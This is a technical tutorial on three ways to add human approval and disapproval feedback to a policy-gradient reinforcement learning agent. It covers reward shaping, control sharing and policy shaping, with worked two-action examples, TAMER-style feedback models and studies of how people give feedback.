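# Reward shaping, control sharing and policy shaping: three ways to put human feedback into a policy-gradient agent

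## The learner, the feedback and the three places to put it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards how to act on its environment, which might be a game, a simulated robot or a piece of software. A policy-gradient agent, one common kind, holds an explicit probability for each action in each situation and learns by raising the probability of actions that led to high reward.

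A policy-gradient agent usually starts with no knowledge of its task and spends much of its early experience on actions that any onlooker could have warned it against. Since the early 2000s, researchers have looked for ways to use human feedback to help, most often signals of approval and disapproval. Reward shaping uses these signals to change the reward, control sharing uses them to choose some actions in place of the agent, and policy shaping uses them to reweight the probabilities from which the agent picks its actions. Control sharing and policy shaping both break the policy-gradient update's assumption that the actions were sampled from the policy being updated.

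### The task and the two kinds of reward

At each step the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, and receives a reward r and a new state. The standard model, a Markov decision process, has the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return G is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

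G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected return.

The task reward defines the task and must be kept separate from anything a person adds. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) uses chess to illustrate the difference. A typical task reward in chess is zero on every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It carries little information and comes late, but it is flawless by definition because it determines what counts as playing well. A person watching the game can judge a move within seconds, with some idea of where it leads. That judgement is rich in information but often wrong, because people make mistakes, get bored and accept low standards. Knox and Stone therefore let the human signal guide the agent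 and kept the task reward as the only measure of success.

People also tire of pressing buttons, so many systems learn a feedback model h(s, a), which predicts how the person would judge action a in state s. Knox and Stone's earlier TAMER framework fits h to the trainer's signals and then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The three methods here keep the task reward and use h, or the raw signal, alongside it.

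### The policy gradient

An agent with a handful of actions commonly gets its probabilities from a softmax. The policy's parameters θ, which may be the weights of a neural network, produce a score z for each action, the logit, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Only the differences between logits affect the action probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit cancels out. If the logits are finite, every action has a nonzero probability.

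To improve the policy the agent needs to know how its expected return changes with θ. The difficulty is that the environment's workings are unknown to it, so it cannot differentiate through them. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard way round, and a task with one state and one step shows the whole idea. The expected reward is J = Σ_a π(a) r(a). Its gradient is Σ_a ∇π(a) r(a). Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the same gradient equals

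∇J = Σ_a π(a) · r(a) · ∇log π(a)

and this is an average, over actions drawn from π, of the reward times the gradient of the action's log-probability. The agent can estimate an average by sampling. It needs no model of the environment, only the reward it received and the derivative of its own policy. Over longer episodes the return G takes the place of r, counted from the step in question, since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it.

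This leads to the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays an episode with its current policy, computes the return G that followed each action, and moves the parameters slightly along G · ∇log π(a | s). A high return makes the action more likely next time. The gradient estimate is right on average but noisy, because an episode may turn out well or badly for reasons that have little to do with any one action.

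Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return reduces the noise. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action, and under that condition it leaves the expected gradient where it was:

Σ_a π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇Σ_a π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so their sum has no gradient. The usual baseline is V(s), the return the policy gets on average from that state. What remains after the subtraction is an estimate of the advantage, Adv(s, a): how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The update in its simplest useful form is then

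θ ← θ + η · Adv(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s)

where η is the step size.

The agent has to learn V(s). In an actor-critic method, a second function, the critic, estimates it, and the policy is the actor. After each step the agent computes the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. This error is a one-sample estimate of the advantage, and the agent uses it to correct both the critic and the actor. It is much less noisy than a full return but is somewhat biased as long as the critic is wrong. Because the error includes the reward, anything added to the reward affects the critic as well as the policy.

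### An example with two actions

A small example has one state and two actions. Action A earns a task reward of 1, action B earns 0, and the episode ends after one choice. The policy has a single parameter z, the logit of A minus the logit of B, so π(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The agent starts with a poor policy that picks A with probability 0.1, so z starts at −2.20. The step size is 1. A person watches and approves of A, so h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 0.

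Without the person's feedback, the agent's average reward is 0.1, so the advantage of A is 0.9 and that of B is −0.1. The derivative of log π(A) with respect to z is 1 − π(A) = 0.9, and that of log π(B) is −π(A) = −0.1.

| Action drawn | Chance | Advantage | Gradient of log-probability | Step in z | π(A) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.81 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.01 | 0.101 |

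Drawing A once doubles its probability. Drawing B also raises A's probability, because B did worse than average, but the increase is tiny. The expected step is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Without the baseline, the agent would move by 0.9 after drawing A and stay put after drawing B. The expected step would still be 0.09, but its variance would be 0.073 instead of 0.058.

The second column shows that the agent learns quickly once it tries A, but rarely tries it. About one time in three, it will go ten rounds without trying A, and by then π(A) will have risen only to about 0.11. A person who knows that A is right could shorten the wait, and the three methods differ in whether they require the agent to draw A first.

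### Why it matters who chose the action

The policy gradient is an average over actions weighted by π(a | s). The algorithm doesn't need to multiply by these weights because it samples actions from the policy, so an action with probability 0.1 already makes up about a tenth of the samples. If something other than the policy picks the actions, the samples are weighted differently and their average is no longer the gradient of the agent's expected return. Methods that need samples from the current policy, such as REINFORCE and the basic actor-critic, are called on-policy.

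Suppose a fair coin picks the action in the example while the agent applies its usual update. The average step becomes 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, which is more than four times the true gradient, though it happens to point in the right direction. Now suppose both actions give a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and the update has no baseline. When the agent samples actions from its own policy, the average step is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. With the coin, it is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, so the policy drifts towards A only because the coin picks A more often than the policy would. The proof that a baseline leaves the average step unchanged also fails with the coin, because it weights the actions by π.

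The standard fix is importance sampling. The behaviour distribution μ(a | s) gives the probabilities with which the actions were drawn. Multiplying each update by the ratio π(a | s)/μ(a | s) restores the missing weights. With the coin, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for B, so the average step in the original task returns to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.81 + 1.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.09.

Murphy sets out the conditions for this correction. Every action that π might take must have a nonzero probability under μ, or there are no samples of it to reweight. The policy μ must also be known or estimated, so practical systems store each action's probability alongside the action. Over a long episode, the exact correction is a product of ratios, one per step, and its variance grows large when the two policies differ much. Designers therefore often cap the ratios and correct only the current action.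 This does not correct for which states μ visits, so an agent steered by a person still sees the states the person steers it to. The example has only one state, so it does not have this problem.

A ratio of the same form sits inside proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, π_old, and then makes several updates from it. After the first update the policy already differs from the one that acted, so PPO weights each sample by ρ = π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s). It also limits how far one batch can move the policy, by maximising the average of

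min( ρ · Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv )

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is a small number. Take ε = 0.2 and a sample in which the agent drew A. Its advantage is positive, and the objective stops growing once ρ passes 1.2, that is, once π(A) reaches 0.12. The plain update above went to 0.20 on the same sample. For a draw of B, with its negative advantage, the incentive to lower B's probability ends when that falls from 0.9 to 0.72.

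Clipping limits the size of the change but doesn't correct for where the sample came from. PPO's ratio has π_old in the denominator, which is correct when π_old chose the action. When a person influenced the choice, the action came from μ, so a program that still logs π_old computes the ratio with the wrong denominator.

### Three formulas

All three methods use the human weight β, which sets how strongly the feedback acts. In reward shaping the agent learns from the sum of the task reward and the weighted feedback:

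r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · h(s, a)

Control sharing hands over the choice itself. With probability β, capped at 1, the action is the one that the feedback model rates highest, or the one the person picks on the spot. Otherwise the agent draws from its policy as usual. Calling the favoured action a*, the behaviour distribution is

μ(a | s) = β · 1[a = a*] + (1 − β) · π(a | s)

where the bracket is 1 for the favoured action and 0 for every other.

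Policy shaping multiplies. It takes a feedback policy π_F(a | s), the probability of each action being the right one judged from the feedback alone, and combines it with the agent's policy:

μ(a | s) = π(a | s) · π_F(a | s) / Σ_b π(b | s) · π_F(b | s)

If π_F is proportional to exp(β · h(s, a)), multiplying it by a softmax policy with logits z_a gives a product proportional to exp(z_a + β · h(s, a)). Action biasing, which adds β times the feedback to each logit when the agent chooses an action, is therefore equivalent to policy shaping with this π_F.

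The symbol β means something different in each method. In reward shaping, it sets how much task reward a unit of approval is worth, so a sensible value depends on the size of the task rewards. In control sharing, it is a probability. In action biasing, it acts on the scale of the logits. A β of 0.5 in one method has no fixed equivalent in another, so using the same β for all three does not give the human equal influence in each.

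The methods enter the learning loop at these points:

1. The agent observes the state and computes π(a | s) for every action. Policy shaping reweights these probabilities before the draw.
2. The agent draws an action. Control sharing replaces some of the draws.
3. The environment returns the task reward. Reward shaping adds the feedback to it.
4. The agent works out the return and the advantage, and updates the critic and the policy.

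Reward shaping does not change the first two steps. The agent still draws from its own policy, so the on-policy assumption holds and the gradient is a correct gradient of a changed objective. The person's approval of A does not affect behaviour until the agent has drawn A or the critic has learned from the altered rewards. Control sharing and policy shaping instead affect the next action and leave the objective unchanged, but they make μ differ from π.

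### Where the comparison comes from

Most of the candidates came from Knox and Stone's 2010 experiments. Two people had each trained a TAMER agent on Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Knox and Stone then used the resulting feedback models to help an ordinary reinforcement learner in eight different ways. These included adding h to the reward, choosing actions by h, adding h to the action scores, giving h to the learner as an extra input, and starting the learner's value estimates from h. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) kept the four methods that had worked and named them reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. They added a pole-balancing task, varied β, and let the person step in while the agent was learning. They favoured the two methods that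 affect only the choice of action. They argued that reward shaping steers exploration "only indirectly", by changing the signal from which the agent learns.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) objected in *Policy Shaping* that all four techniques required somebody to choose a number, on the scale of a reward or a value, to stand for "right" or "wrong". They instead treated the signal as a label that gives evidence on whether the action was the best one in that state. Their algorithm, Advise, computes π_F from the labels and multiplies it with the policy the agent has learned from reward. This is the Bayes-optimal way to combine two sources of evidence if they are conditionally independent. They compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping on small grid versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher.

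None of these learners was a policy-gradient agent. Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ), and Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning. Both methods are value-based, meaning they estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking an action in a state, and derive their behaviour from the estimates. This matters when feedback interferes with the choice of action. If a Q-learner takes action A at someone else's suggestion and receives a reward of 1, it moves its estimate for A towards 1, regardless of how likely it was to pick A itself. SARSA is more affected by the interference, because its update uses the next action actually taken and its estimates therefore partly describe the assisted behaviour, but it doesn't weight samples by action probabilities either. The policy-gradient update does. Knox and Stone wrote in 2010 that their analysis "will not apply to policy search algorithms", the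 class to which policy-gradient methods belong. Their ranking is a reason to try acting on the choice of action in a policy-gradient agent, but it is weak evidence that doing so will work there without a correction.

### The same words for different things

Other papers use these names differently. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, classify methods by whether advice enters at the reward, the value function, the policy or the decision. They put action biasing and control sharing under policy shaping, together with Advise and with COACH, an algorithm that uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage in the update. They use a fourth label, decision biasing, for advice that steers a single choice without any stored model of the adviser. Under this scheme, a person who overrides the agent by hand is biasing decisions, but a learned model that overrides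 it is shaping the policy. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, also put control sharing and action biasing under policy shaping. They note that "shaping" has an older sense, training a complex behaviour by rewarding its parts, which is what Knox and Stone meant by shaping an agent.

The term "reward shaping" is also used inconsistently. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) applies it to any method that treats feedback as a reward or a value, even one that discards the task reward, and so counts TAMER as reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls TAMER "reward replacement" and classifies policy shaping and COACH as "reward-adjacent guidance".

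Here, reward shaping means adding to a task reward that stays in place. Policy shaping means multiplying the agent's probabilities, and control sharing keeps its own name, as it did in the comparison by Griffith and colleagues. Control sharing gives the favoured action a probability of at least β, however small the agent's own probability for it, whereas policy shaping can leave that action rare if the agent's own probability is small enough. The distinction matters for a policy-gradient agent because the two methods produce different behaviour distributions from the same feedback, and different ratios π/μ in the update.

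## Turning approval and disapproval into a usable signal

The person supervising the agent has one button for "good" and another for "bad". Reward shaping, control sharing and policy shaping need either a value h(s, a) for the current action or a probability that each action is right. A designer has to decide what a press means and how to extend a few hundred presses to states and actions that the person never judged.

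### Four readings of "good"

Suppose a chess-playing agent gives up a bishop for an attack that wins ten moves later, and the trainer presses "good".

Reward shaping treats the press as a reward of +1 and adds it to the return like any task reward. The agent then values the sacrifice, the moves that led up to it, and any position from which more presses are likely to follow. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) cites a 2001 system that used critique directly as a reward, and notes that later work found it more efficient to treat critique as information about the policy.

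Under the judgement reading, the trainer has already considered where the sacrifice leads, so the press reflects its long-run worth. Adding up later presses would count the same consequences twice. Najar and Chetouani find an early version of this reading in Dorigo and Colombetti, who set the discount factor for human feedback to zero in 1994. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, show that the reward and judgement readings differ only in the discount factor. They split the agent's value estimate into a part learned from task reward and a part learned from feedback, and give the feedback its own discount factor, γ_h. If the trainer approves of ten moves in a row at +1 each, the first move has a feedback value of 9.56 when γ_h is 0.99, about 2 when it is 0.5, and exactly 1 when it is 0. At zero, the feedback part is h, and adding it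 to the action scores gives action biasing. Control sharing also fits this reading, since it takes the action with the highest h without adding up later feedback.

Read as a label, the press is evidence that the sacrifice was the right move in that position. Ten presses for the same move make it more certain that the move is right, but they don't mean it is ten times better. Policy shaping uses feedback in this form, and Griffith and colleagues describe the trainer by two numbers. Consistency, C, is the probability that a signal is correct, and likelihood, L, is the probability that the trainer gives one. A trainer with C = 0.9 and L = 0.2 who watches 1,000 actions gives about 200 signals, about 180 of them correct. At C = 0.5, the signals carry no information about which move is right, however high L is.

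Under the comparison reading, "good" means better than what the agent usually does, which is the definition of a positive advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) treats feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. In the earlier two-action example, action A has an advantage of 0.9 when the agent picks it one time in ten, but only 0.1 when the agent picks it nine times in ten. A trainer who judges by comparison would approve strongly at first and hardly at all later, even though A itself has not changed. Such feedback can replace the advantage in the policy-gradient update, but a stored model of the feedback becomes outdated as the agent improves.

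### From button presses to a feedback model

Control sharing and policy shaping need a judgement of the available actions before the agent moves, but a person judges only the action the agent has just taken, and often gives no feedback at all. Knox and colleagues ran Mountain Car at seven steps per second, so a trainer who pressed a button every two seconds would give one signal per fourteen actions. A feedback model supplies the missing judgements and remains available after the person leaves.

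Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out the TAMER procedure for fitting one:

1. At each step, the program logs the time and a list of numbers, called features, that describe the state and the action.
2. When a signal arrives, the program divides it among the recent actions according to how likely the person was to be reacting to each.
3. It compares the signal with what the model predicted for those actions and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If there was no signal, it leaves the model alone.
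4. It predicts h for every action available in the new state.

The second step is credit assignment. Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to one action and that the person's delay follows a known probability density f. An action that began t₂ seconds before the signal and ended t₁ seconds before it gets the credit

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

In the Mountain Car experiment, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were assumed to be equally likely. The table below shows the credits for a press at the end of a step. The predictions in the last column are invented.

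| Time before the press | Credit | Current prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.375 | −0.4 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.375 | 0 |

The latest action gets no credit because nobody reacts that fast. The predictions, weighted by credit, add up to −0.10. If the person pressed "good", worth +1, the error is 1.10. Knox and Stone used a linear model, which predicts a weighted sum of the features. They changed each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the credit-weighted sum of that weight's feature values.

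Deep TAMER, a later version that uses a neural network, compares each action's prediction with the full signal and uses the credits to weight the squared errors. In the example, the three credited actions have separate errors of 0.8, 1.4 and 1.0. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER did well on Atari Bowling with a uniform delay density from 0.28 to 4 seconds and far worse with a gamma density concentrated on short delays. When actions are several seconds apart, the designer can skip this step because the person has time to judge each one.

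Leaving the model unchanged during silence also avoids diluting the trainer's signal. If a trainer gives +1 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones with consistency C, the average signal for a right action is C − (1 − C) = 2C − 1, which is 0.8 when C is 0.9. If the program recorded each silence as a zero, the average would be L(2C − 1), where L is the probability of feedback, or 0.16 when L is 0.2. Good actions that the trainer rarely commented on would look mediocre, and every prediction would sink towards zero after the trainer stopped.

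Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris and nineteen train Mountain Car agents. After two practice runs, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The fastest comparable learner without a trainer peaked at 50 lines after 120 games. But methods that searched directly for a good policy reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents with the five best trainers beat both versions of the SARSA(λ) learner, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned over twenty episodes. The feedback model therefore helps an agent learn quickly at first, but how well the agent performs depends on the trainer, and it reaches a limit that the task reward may help it exceed.

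### Where the model has no data

A regression model returns a number for any input, even if the trainer never judged anything similar. With a linear model that starts at zero, h = 0 can mean that the trainer gave mixed signals or none. Knox and colleagues (2011) instead used nearest neighbours, averaging the √d most similar of each action's d samples. With 100 samples, the prediction is the average of ten, even if all ten are far from the current state. The problem grows after the trainer stops giving feedback, because the agent keeps learning and reaches states that its earlier policy never visited.

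An ensemble can reveal some of these gaps. The designer trains several feedback models on different random resamples of the signals and compares their predictions. If five models predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the program can use the feedback at full strength. If they predict 0.9, −0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.53. In that case the program should shrink h towards zero or, in control sharing, leave the choice to the agent. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since models with the same design and data can make the same mistake. An ensemble also cannot detect a trainer who is consistently wrong.

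Noise-aware losses deal with mistaken signals where there is data. Let q be the model's probability that an action is right. If the trainer's signals are correct with probability C, the probability of seeing the label "right" is

Cq + (1 − C)(1 − q)

and the designer fits q by maximising the likelihood of the observed labels under this formula. Suppose C is 0.8 and the trainer has called an action right eight times out of ten. An ordinary classifier would settle on 0.8. The noise-aware fit gives q = 1, because a trainer who errs a fifth of the time would produce just this record for an action that is always right. The formula also limits the damage from a slip of the finger: a "wrong" label costs at most −log 0.2, or 1.6, however confident the model was.

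The correction needs an estimate of C, which the designer can get by asking the trainer to judge some actions whose quality is already known. It also assumes that the trainer's errors are random. If the trainer always misjudges one manoeuvre, such as backing away from the goal to gain speed in Mountain Car, the noise-aware loss makes the model more confident in the mistake.

### How people use the buttons

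Untrained people who taught a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen gave more positive than negative feedback. Poole and Lee list this positive bias as a regular feature of human feedback, which they say also changes over time and depends on the agent's current policy. The effect of the bias depends on the method. Adding 0.5 to every value of h changes neither the highest-rated action, which control sharing uses, nor the softmax probabilities in action biasing. In reward shaping, the same change rewards the agent for every extra step it spends in the episode.

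Positive bias also makes a single value of C misleading. Suppose that when a trainer gives a signal, they approve of 95% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones. An approval is 2.4 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, while a disapproval is 12 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. This trainer's "bad" carries far more information than their "good", so the feedback model should have separate error rates for the two buttons.

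The people in the kitchen experiment also used the reward button to guide the robot's next action. TAMER assigns credit only to past actions, so it would credit such a signal to whatever the robot had just done. No choice of delay density can correct this. A separate control for suggesting the next action lets people give this guidance without using the reward button.

Trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not make the agent play any better. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. They advised designers to give recent samples more weight. L can depend on the agent as well as the person. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, investigated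 how behaviour unrelated to the task could draw more and better feedback from trainers.

A trainer's silence may mean approval, doubt or absence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, collected feedback from 26 people on two Pac-Man boards and tried several interpretations of silence. Both the interpretation and the instructions given to the trainers affected how useful the data was. For example, if a trainer comments on 60% of wrong actions and 20% of right ones, silence follows 40% of wrong actions and 80% of right ones, so it is two-to-one evidence that the action was right. If the trainer comments equally often on both, silence is not evidence either way. Since instructions can change which actions trainers comment on, a designer should decide how to interpret silence before writing the instructions.

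Cederborg and colleagues also compared the human data with critiques from an oracle, a program that judged every action against one known winning policy. The agent did better with the human data. They suggest that people may not discourage an agent from exploring other ways to win, whereas this oracle would mark a good move as wrong if it differed from the one its policy would choose. Experiments with simulated teachers of this kind, which are common in the field, can therefore underestimate the value of human feedback.

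### Reinforcement or communication

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people give rewards for a learner to collect or as signs of which actions are correct. In the task, a virtual dog had to walk around the edge of a three-by-three grid to a house in the far corner without entering the garden. If each correct step earns a treat, a dog that wants treats can earn more by circling back and repeating steps than by going home, while a dog that takes the treats as signs will go home. Ho and colleagues therefore checked whether people's feedback gave the dog a net reward for circling.

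In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 isolated actions on a scale from −1, an electric shock, to +1, a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to receiving neither. According to these judgements, 36 of the 39 had rated the actions in a way that gave the dog a net reward for completing at least one loop. One six-step loop through the garden earned an average total of +1.20. A follow-up with 80 people found no difference between a scale of physical rewards and punishments and a scale of praise and scolding.

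To test whether people would withdraw the treats once the dog had learned, the second set of experiments used a dog that improved on a fixed schedule. After two days of perfect behaviour, the loop still earned +0.67 on average. After seven days, people were still rewarding the intermediate steps, but the loop earned only +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero.

In the third set, the dogs learned from the feedback. The first of these experiments assigned 180 people to six learning algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that inferred the correct actions. People taught the full task to both inferring learners but to none of the reward-maximising ones, which learned to stay on the path but kept circling to collect rewards. All six could learn the task from simulated teachers that rewarded only reaching the goal and punished mistakes. People did not reduce the rewards that caused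 the circling, even when they could plainly see it. Repeating the experiment with dogs that never explored at random gave a similar result.

These results are strong evidence against the reward reading, at least where human feedback is the learner's only reward. Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expected a punishment that communicates disapproval at no cost to work as well as one that imposes a cost. The evidence for the label reading is weaker. In the first experiment, a cluster of 15 people rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, but another cluster of 16 approved of any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. A program that treated their approval as a label for the best action would learn that walking backwards was right. Rewards that shrink as the dog improves also fit the comparison reading, and these experiments were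 not designed to separate it from the label reading.

### Other feedback and other judges

A person can tell an agent more than "good" or "bad". Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, some concerning the person, some the interface and some the model that learns from it. In their formal description, a signal depends on the state of all three when it is given, including how tired the person is and how far training has progressed. A model h(s, a) omits these conditions. A designer who logs the time, the trainer and the policy version with each signal can at least check later whether the same action received different judgements.

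Metz and colleagues regard the pairwise comparison, the usual format for training language models, as a very limited form of feedback. The person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Applied to two actions in the same state, the standard model gives the probability of preferring a to b as

1 / (1 + exp(−(h(s, a) − h(s, b))))

If people prefer action a to the other action three times out of four, h(s, a) is higher than the other action's value by log 3, or 1.10. The formula contains only this difference, so these choices cannot show whether both actions are good or both are bad. Control sharing and action biasing need only differences within a state. Reward shaping also needs the overall level, which has to come from another kind of feedback.

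An AI model can also give the feedback instead of a person. The program describes the state and the action to a language model, or shows it an image, and asks whether the action is right. The model doesn't tire and can assess every available action before the agent moves, so L can be close to 1 and signals are no longer delayed. Its consistency still needs to be measured. Its errors may also be systematic, in which case repeating a question yields the same wrong answer.

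Having a person judge a sample of the same actions measures how often the person and the AI model agree, not how often the model is right, which is its C. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of yes-or-no questions. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are still wrong on 10% of them. To detect shared mistakes, the designer needs some actions whose quality is known from the task reward.

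## Adding the feedback to the reward

Once a designer has a feedback model, reward shaping takes one changed line of code. Wherever the learner used the task reward r, it now uses r + βh(s, a). In an actor-critic, the temporal-difference error becomes

δ = r + βh(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the rest of the program stays the same. The feedback reaches both the critic and the actor through δ. The raw signal can also take the place of h, with nothing added while the person is silent.

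Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, used raw signals in this way. Their actor-critic agent adjusted the left elbow of a small humanoid robot about 33 times a second to copy the movement of the right elbow. In one condition, the task reward was +1 when the left elbow was close enough to the target and −0.5 otherwise. The trainer could press one key to give +1 and another to give −0.5, and the program added the two rewards. On the simulated robot, the agent made smaller errors with the sum than with this task reward alone, and the largest errors with the trainer's reward alone, but the human trials had only one subject.

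Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) kept the values +1 and −0.5 in a later study with 13 trainers, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, so that the feedback would have the same range as the task reward. Matching the ranges gives a reasonable first guess at β when the designer knows nothing else. The trainers gave less feedback when they also had to steer the robot with their forearm muscles.

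### From a button press to a different action

In the two-action example, suppose the person now disapproves of B as well as approving of A, so h(A) = 1 and h(B) = −1. With β = 1, the reward is 2 for A and −1 for B. The agent still picks A with probability 0.1, so its average reward is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7.

| Action drawn | Chance | Shaped reward | Advantage | Step in z | π(A) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
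| A | 0.1 | 2 | 2.7 | +2.43 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.9 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.03 | 0.103 |

The expected step is 0.1 × 2.43 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.27, three times the 0.09 from the task reward alone. One expected update raises π(A) to about 0.127, compared with 0.108 without feedback. If the agent keeps taking expected steps, π(A) passes one half after 5 updates instead of 14.

The feedback speeds up learning but doesn't affect the next action. Although the person's opinion of A was available before the agent moved, the agent still picks A with probability 0.10. The agent must sample A from its unchanged policy, estimate the advantage, correct the critic and average the gradient over its batch before the policy moves by one step.

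This is what Knox and Stone meant by saying that shaping guides exploration only indirectly. Disapproval of B doesn't speed up learning much either. The agent receives it on most draws, but once the critic predicts an average reward of −0.7, a reward of −1 is only slightly below the prediction and moves z by just 0.03.

### Approving an action the agent almost never tries

The expected step follows a simple formula. Write p for π(A) and r′ for the shaped reward. The expected shaped reward is J = p · r′(A) + (1 − p) · r′(B), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

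dJ/dz = p(1 − p) · (r′(A) − r′(B))

Feedback affects the policy gradient only by widening the gap between the two rewards from 1 to 1 + 2β. The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the policy and is close to zero when the agent almost never picks A.

| π(A) before | p(1 − p) | Expected step, β = 1 | π(A) after, no feedback | π(A) after, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.679 |
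| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.108 | 0.127 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.030 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.003 | 0.001001 | 0.001003 |

Even with the person's help, an agent that starts at 0.01 needs about 38 expected updates to pass one half, and one that starts at 0.001 needs about 340. With more than two actions, the expected gradient for an action's logit is π(a) · Adv(a), so approval of a rare action also has little expected effect on its logit. Shaping is therefore weakest when the agent is overlooking a good action, which is when a person would most like to help.

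Raising β speeds up the expected update but makes sampled updates too large. In the example, β would have to be about 12 for one expected update to raise π(A) from 0.1 to 0.5. At that weight, a single draw of A adds 20 to z and leaves B with a probability of about one in 70 million, so the agent would in effect stop exploring after one press. The feedback would also outweigh the task reward by 24 to 1, so a trainer who confused the two actions would teach the agent the wrong one. PPO's clipping prevents the jump, but it also prevents the speed-up, because the limit of 0.12 in the earlier PPO example is the same whether β is 1 or 12.

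Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a more general version of this result for language models, which choose each word or word fragment by a softmax. When the reward has low variance over the current policy's outputs, the gradient is small and cannot grow quickly during training. In the example, feedback of ±1 has a variance of 4p(1 − p), which is 0.36 when p is 0.1 and 0.04 when p is 0.01. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

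The proof implies that a feedback model's accuracy does not determine how fast a policy learns from it. Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, yet a policy learns more slowly from it than from one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, because the accurate model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to produce. The same model can also work well for one policy and poorly for another. Before training, a designer can sample a few actions from the current policy in each of several states and check how much βh varies within each state. If it barely varies, the feedback will have little effect at first, even if it is accurate.

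### What else weakens the signal

Approval of the action just taken enters δ immediately. An earlier action that made the approved one possible gets credit through V(s′), which the critic must first learn. Suppose an action leads to a state where the person always approves of the agent's next action, so the feedback there is worth +1. If V(s′) starts at 0 and each visit reduces the critic's error by a tenth, V(s′) reaches 0.1 after one visit, 0.52 after seven and 0.90 after 22. While V(s′) is too low, the earlier action gets too little credit. An outdated V(s) is less of a problem because it acts only as a baseline.

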